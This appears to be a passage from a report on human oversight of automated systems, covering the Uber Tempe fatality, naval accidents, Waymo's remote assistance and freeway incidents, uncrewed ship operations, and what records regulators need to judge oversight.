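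### Tempe, 2018: a safety driver who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

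| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
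| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of their earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object, often a stationary one. Its designers also had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

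Uber included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it relied on the operator.

But this reliance on the operator began too late. At 44 mph, the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even with an immediate alert and a perfect reaction, the operator could not have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian, though an alert might have reduced the force of the impact or prompted the operator to swerve.

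The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

Earlier on the same trip, the system warned that it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. The operator did not manage the takeover that was needed 19 minutes after that. A quick response to an alert is therefore poor evidence that someone is monitoring.

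Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a separate track test also showed that the car would stop or slow significantly.

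About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely checked the video recordings of the operators, but in the year before the crash they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber therefore had evidence that the operators, its main safeguard, were unreliable.

### What went wrong repeatedly

The time available in the four accidents ranged from a few seconds to 33 hours, so lack of time cannot explain all of them. More time helps only after someone has noticed a sign of trouble. Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day but did not know there was a problem. In the canal experiment at NTNU, by contrast, participants knew they had to watch for trouble, and everyone who had 60 seconds took control before the collision.

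On the destroyer and Manawanui, people quickly noticed the problem but mistakenly thought working equipment had broken. A remote operator whose ship does not respond to an order would have even more explanations to consider, including a delayed or broken radio link. IMO's Code already calls for clear feedback on commands. These accidents suggest that when an order has no effect because another station or the autopilot has control, the display should show that reason beside the control the operator is using.

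More alarms would not have been enough. On Manawanui, an electronic chart alarm started sounding more than two and a half minutes before the grounding, and nobody on the recording commented on it. The crew had already seen the danger from the reef, and an alarm about it would not have alerted them to the autopilot they had overlooked.

Most of the conditions for failure existed before the last watch began. Royal Majesty's autopilot could not recognise invalid position data. The destroyer's crew had too little training on its steering system, and the navy had never formally cleared Manawanui for the survey work it was doing. Uber had removed a second operator and a second braking system. A regulator could have found each of these weaknesses before the accidents.

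### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an automated system's failure on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

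An accident fits this description fully only if the operator takes most of the blame and had little chance of preventing the harm.

| Accident | How investigators assigned cause | Could the people on duty have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Officers' overreliance on automation and failure to act on warning signs, together with the company's training and the system's design | Yes, by checking the other receiver or acting on the lookouts' reports |
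| John S. McCain | The navy's lack of oversight, which led to poor training and procedures | In principle, but they did not understand the controls well enough |
| Manawanui | Human errors as the direct cause, with twelve contributing factors | Yes, by switching off the autopilot |
| Tempe | The operator's failure to monitor, with Uber's safety failings, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's actions contributing | Yes, by watching the road |

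None of the four investigations completely fits Elish's description. In all four, investigators looked well beyond the person at the controls, and in at least three cases that person could realistically have prevented the accident.

In 2019 the NTSB put the navy's inadequate oversight first in its account of the destroyer collision, and the operator's inattention first in its account of the Tempe crash. The difference is partly justified, because the sailors were using controls they had not learned properly, whereas the Tempe operator was breaking a rule. But the NTSB also called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If such lapses are typical, a company makes a design error when it relies on one person to avoid them.

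The emphasis of an accident investigation can change over time, as it did after HMNZS Manawanui ran aground. In New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the head of the navy attributed the grounding to "a series of human errors". The final report, released in April 2025, listed twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision, planning and leadership.

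Many people therefore probably heard about the human errors first. HMNZS Manawanui's controls let an officer order full power astern while the thrusters pushed ahead, but none of the factors in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) concerns the design of those controls. The NTSB did fault the destroyer's controls for a similar confusion.

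Investigation reports also only partly test Elish's claim, because the NTSB leaves assigning blame to courts, employers and the press. The destroyer's commanding officer pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018. In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

These outcomes support a narrower version of the claim. Individuals were punished even where investigators found that organisations had made the accident more likely. But the commander had chosen to change how the crew controlled the ship close to other traffic, and the operator had chosen to watch a show. A remote master held responsible for a collision that happened while the radio link was down would fit Elish's description much better.

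### The Minab school strike: an incomplete record

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven, an AI-based military system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

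Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, because software can process an old record as intended and still help people attack the wrong building.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared the targets long before. Outsiders cannot tell whether a person failed to check the system or never had a realistic chance to until investigators publish what the system displayed about the building, how old that information was, who received the warnings, and who could have stopped the strike.

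### Why uncrewed ships are missing

No official investigation of comparable depth appears to have been published on an accident with an uncrewed or remotely operated ship. This is weak evidence that such ships are safe, because few are in service, many are small or belong to navies, and governments concentrate full investigations on deaths, lost ships and severe pollution. A near miss with nobody on board may never lead to a public report.

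Even a perfect record so far would not rule out a terrible accident rate. If uncrewed ships had sailed for 100,000 hours without a serious accident, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one accident in 33,000 hours. At that rate, a ship at sea 6,000 hours a year would have a serious accident about every five and a half years.

The evidence from crewed vehicles therefore has to substitute for evidence that does not yet exist. Mode confusion and shared sensor faults could easily occur in a remote operations centre, but other findings apply less well. Royal Majesty's lookouts saw the breaking water directly, while a remote operator might have only a camera image or no view at all.

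### The rescues nobody investigates

Accident reports have a selection bias because investigators study cases where oversight failed and rarely those where it worked. If operators prevent 95 of every 100 potential accidents, investigators see five accidents, and oversight failed in all of them. If operators prevent only 50, investigators see 50 accidents, and oversight again failed in all of them. The reports can therefore show how oversight fails, but not how often it succeeds.

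Uber's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents during automated driving includes one in which an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The swerve may have prevented something much worse, but it is listed as a crash. If the operator had also missed the parked car, there would have been no crash to list. Likewise, the successful three-second handover in Tempe is in a public report only because someone died 19 minutes later.

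Hindsight can also make the correct action look more obvious than it was, even when the investigators' conclusions are right. Once they know that the autopilot was on, they see every thruster movement as a sign of it. The officer had to choose between several explanations while the ship was speeding towards a reef.

The logs that IMO's Code calls for could capture successful human interventions on autonomous ships much better than older vehicles' records did. But owners should keep the logs of uneventful voyages for 30 days, and if nobody collects them in that time, owners can delete the evidence of successful interventions while investigators preserve the evidence of failed ones.

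## How oversight works in operations already running

Accident reports cover days when oversight failed. Several companies already run vessels and cars remotely every day, but most information about their routines comes from the companies themselves. The companies that run ships describe their arrangements in general terms. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published more figures and has far more traffic, so it is the best available comparison, although its remote staff do a different job from a ship's remote operator.

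### Survey vessels with crews ashore

The most established uncrewed work at sea is surveying and inspection rather than carrying cargo. Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) describes uncrewed systems moving from trials into regular use, for example to inspect pipelines.

One such vessel is the 24-metre Reach Remote 1, which maps and inspects the seabed with nobody on board. It and a sister vessel now sail in the North Sea and in Australian waters (Fenstad, 2026, *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*). A vice president of Reach told Fenstad that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on crewed vessels. This is close to the standard in IMO's Code. MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Unveils Arctic Hunter USV* (2026) reports that DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority have approved uncrewed-vessel technology from Kongsberg,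 a Norwegian equipment maker. The approvals show that the authorities accepted the case for the technology, but not how often operators have had to step in since.

Kongsberg and the research institute SINTEF want to extend this kind of operation to several ships per crew, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. The crew ashore now has a full overview of Reach Remote 1. In their SEAMLESS research project's design, the crew would normally see only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship had a problem, an alert would sound and the screens would switch to the full overview. If several ships had problems at once, another crew ashore would take responsibility for some of them.

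Cargo ships have the strongest reason to use one crew to oversee several ships. Reach Remote 1 saves money and fuel largely because it replaces a much bigger ship. Krogness puts the savings at 90% in emissions and 75% in crew. A cargo ship has to stay big enough for its cargo, so SINTEF's researcher expects the benefit to come from sharing a crew across several ships. But this arrangement has the least support from simulator experiments.

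Passing ships to another crew reduces the overload but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose three crews with six ships each share one reserve crew, and each ship independently needs attention 10% of the time. At least one crew would have two or more ships needing attention at once about 31% of the time. Two or more crews would need the reserve at once about 3.6% of the time, or about 17 minutes in an eight-hour watch. The reserve crew would also be taking over a ship already in trouble that it had not been following. Where possible, it would be safer to hand over the quiet ships and leave the troubled one with the crew that knows its situation.

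The president of data services at Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, describes two kinds of operation in Haagensen (2026), *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. In coastal surveillance in the Middle East, a small team in an onshore control centre monitors several vessels and intervenes when necessary. On the company's large survey ships, a reduced crew stays on board, while specialists ashore operate survey equipment, check data and watch for marine mammals but do not operate the ship.

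Haagensen says this way of working is more demanding than a conventional operation because nobody can quickly reach a vessel to fix it. He wants robust communications, and he wants designers to plan recovery procedures in advance. He does not say how many vessels each operator handles or what a vessel does when its link fails, so outsiders cannot compare the surveillance work with the experiments on one, three or six vessels.

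### A cargo ship that still carries two people

Marit is an all-electric Norwegian cargo vessel designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. According to Krogness, it was awaiting final approval in July 2026 and still had two people on board who could take control if necessary.

The two people on board can steer if the radio link fails, look out of the window, and check whether a hatch is closed. Their presence also makes Marit's record harder to interpret. A year of safe crossings with them on board would be good evidence for that arrangement, but it would support removing them only if the company had recorded what they did, including small corrections that nobody ashore noticed.

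### An empty bridge in the open ocean

A Korean project would keep the whole crew on board but leave the bridge empty only under specified low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage with little traffic. In June 2026 the shipping company Polaris, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation software affiliate Avikus and the American classification society ABS agreed to study this *conditional unmanned bridge*, with a system that would navigate a 325,000-tonne ore carrier by itself under those conditions.

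This is a concept study, and no ship is yet sailing this way. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under IMO's Code, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Avikus sells navigation software, so it has an interest in that forecast. ABS will independently review the concept's safety, though it is also one of the four partners.

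The most useful part of the plan is the partners' proposed method for deciding when the bridge may be empty. Polaris will draw on real crew operations, including how long people take to respond, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). IMO's Code does not require applicants to provide a response time.

The masters in Wróbel and colleagues' survey estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to get ready in an emergency, and about 10 at the longest. Suppose the ore carrier meets another ship head-on, both making 14 knots, and avoiding action has to begin while they are three nautical miles apart. The master would have to be alerted when the ships were about 4.4 nautical miles apart if getting ready took the average time, and about 7.7 if it took the longest.

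| Time the officer needs | Distance the ships close meanwhile | Distance at which the alarm has to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 minutes | 1.4 nautical miles | 4.4 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | 4.7 nautical miles | 7.7 nautical miles |

If the designers used the average time, slower officers would arrive too late, but using the longest time would require the sensors to detect and assess other vessels almost eight miles away. This is realistic when the other vessel is a large ship, but may not be when it is a small wooden fishing boat. The boundary therefore depends as much on the sensors as on the crew, and even in light traffic, the few vessels around may still be hard to detect.

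The concept still avoids several weaknesses of a remote operations centre, since the crew know the ship, can see the sea and need no radio link to shore. They also stay somewhat in practice, because they navigate the rest of the voyage themselves.

### Waymo's staff answer questions

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The published replies include letters from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

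Waymo's letter describes *remote assistance*, in which a person gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents. Questions range from whether the car is clean to how it could get around an obstacle. A free agent with the right certification answers, and the software decides whether to use the answer. The exchange usually takes seconds, after which the agent returns to the pool and may next help a different car.

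Waymo's agents do not watch cars between requests, so they cannot notice a problem and take over, as the operator in the example watch did. They also do not take over when a car asks for help. Specially trained agents can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had done this outside training. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

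Waymo's and Aurora's safety cases do not depend on a person responding in time, which resembles the reasoning behind the US rules for self-reliant reactors. If a Waymo car loses its connection to remote staff, it is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Waymo has four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and moves work to the others if one fails. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the road safely if nobody answers a request for help.

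These are the companies' own descriptions. Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, which included a visit of several days to one centre. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practices followed an industry standard for remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about procedures and training, but it does not show how often the agents' answers are right.

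### Forty-three cars per agent

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though some cars would have been parked or charging. Waymo has grown since then.

Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of human progress, takes the ratio as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations without human input. The ratio does rule out the idea that people secretly drive the cars. It leaves open how often the cars ask for help, as a rough calculation shows. Seventy agents around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time, or 34 for each of those hours. Suppose that agents spend 70% of their time answering requests:

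| Average time per request | Requests per agent per hour | Requests per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 126 | 3.7 |
| 2 minutes | 21 | 0.6 |

The same staffing could therefore mean several requests per ride or far fewer than one, especially if agents have more spare time than this.

Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen but withholds the rate as a trade secret. It argues that the raw number is not material because the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but it does not apply to the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did, which Markey also asked for. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

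Other companies' ratios of remote operators to cars are hard to compare. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, and the Chinese company Pony.ai reported reaching one for every 20 in early 2025. An operator who has to watch for danger can handle fewer cars than one who only answers questions, so the ratios may differ because the operators do different jobs, as well as because the software differs. For the same reason, Waymo's ratio can't be used to estimate how many ships one person can supervise.

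### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", according to NTSB investigators. The car then illegally passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

Waymo designed its software to reject unsafe advice, but this safeguard is weak when the software cannot determine the fact it needs to judge that advice. Here, the car had requested help with that very fact. Waiting would have been safe, so the human answer made the outcome worse. Software can accept wrong answers from people, just as people accepted wrong recommendations from software in the experiments on machine advice.

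Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated images. The NTSB places the agent in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the mistake. The ordinary delay on the link would not explain it either. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, while an agent needs seconds to look and answer. The delay could still have been much longer on this occasion, and only the log of that session could show whether it was.

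Narrow questions let an agent help without rebuilding full situational awareness, which is why one person can serve so many cars. But they also make it unlikely that the agent, who sees the scene for only a few seconds, will realise that the car has sent the wrong question.

Agents have a different role in a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, the car braked automatically. According to another NTSB account, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. Nobody had expected the agent to prevent the collision, so the case is evidence of how agents respond to emergencies rather than how they supervise driving.

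### Fewer crashes and a freeway ban

Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 News' *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo ran the cars in all three cities, so differences in local roads, local drivers or how the cars were used probably account for much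 of the variation.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from past driving is an imperfect guide to the safety of today's cars. Waymo's safety record is still strong evidence that its cars have been safer than human drivers where they operated. But Waymo says its remote assistance is not meant to help cars avoid collisions as they develop, so the crash figures are mainly evidence about the automation and much less about the remote staff.

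Crash figures also missed a problem on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025.

- *May 2026:* California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed restrictions after cars drove into active construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.
- *June:* Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such entries, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*.
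- *Late July:* Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides.
- *5 November:* Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- *11 November:* The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued them on city streets. The company told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not include them. The incidents still put road workers at risk, and the DMV called the cars an imminent hazard.

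Remote assistance is poorly suited to catching this kind of error. In some of the earlier cases, the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. A car that does not recognise a closure will not request help with it, and no agent is watching. Adding agents would not help unless some monitored the cars or another system detected that a car had entered a closed lane. The missed kayak is an example of the same problem at sea.

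### What a low accident rate can hide

Three fleets can have the same accident rate for different reasons. In this invented example, a dangerous situation is one that leads to a crash unless a person resolves it.

| Fleet | Dangerous situations per million miles | Share that staff resolve | Crashes per million miles | Crashes if staff resolve 20 percentage points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good automation | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1.4 |
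| Good oversight | 20 | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| Easy roads | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |

A regulator who saw only the fourth column could not tell these fleets apart. But if each company gave its staff more vehicles to oversee and the staff missed more problems as a result, crashes would rise fivefold in the second fleet and by only 40% in the first. The third fleet could keep its good record without any staff until the company moved it to harder roads.

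To separate the three explanations, a regulator needs to know how often the system sent a request for help, how often a person intervened, how long each intervention took and what happened afterwards. The regulator also needs to know the conditions of each trip, because worse software or a snowstorm might cause a rise in requests. Records of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are more common than accidents and include problems that neither the system nor its operator detected.

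Few interventions in these records could mean that the machine rarely needs help, or that operators fail to notice when it does. To find out which, investigators would have to check a random sample of uneventful trips for missed dangers, much as Tesla audits a random sample of its remote staff's answers.

### Which records are public

| Record | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Waymo and Zoox do not ask the US road safety regulator to keep their crash descriptions confidential; Waymo also publishes safety statistics |
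| Requests and interventions | All seven companies withhold how often staff step in |
| Delay on the link | Five companies gave Markey's office figures; Aurora and Tesla did not |
| Time to answer a request | Waymo gives only "a matter of seconds" |
| Wrong answers and near misses | Some cases become public through regulators and accident investigators |

The companies have a commercial interest in secrecy, since competitors could use request rates to judge how good their software is. But a regulator could collect the data in confidence and publish totals for each company. California already collects more than it publishes. It heavily redacts its public robotaxi reports at the operators' request (Abdelhalim 2026, *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles*), although the reports still show monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles.

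California's 2026 rules add standards for remote staff and require broader reporting, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. How much outsiders learn will depend on what the companies can still redact. Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

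None of the ship operators described here appears to publish regular figures on requests, interventions or near misses. Their fleets are small, so a single year would produce few events, and companies could combine their figures only if they counted events the same way. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry lacks a common benchmark for autonomous navigation and has paid too little attention to how people will supervise and intervene. Kei is a vice president at ABS, which will assess the unmanned bridge.

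IMO's experience-building phase could supply common definitions. The Lavik–Oppedal ferries may provide initial data sooner, because Fjord1's contract requires it to log every manual override. The log would be most useful if it also recorded why the captain stepped in and what the ferry would otherwise have done.
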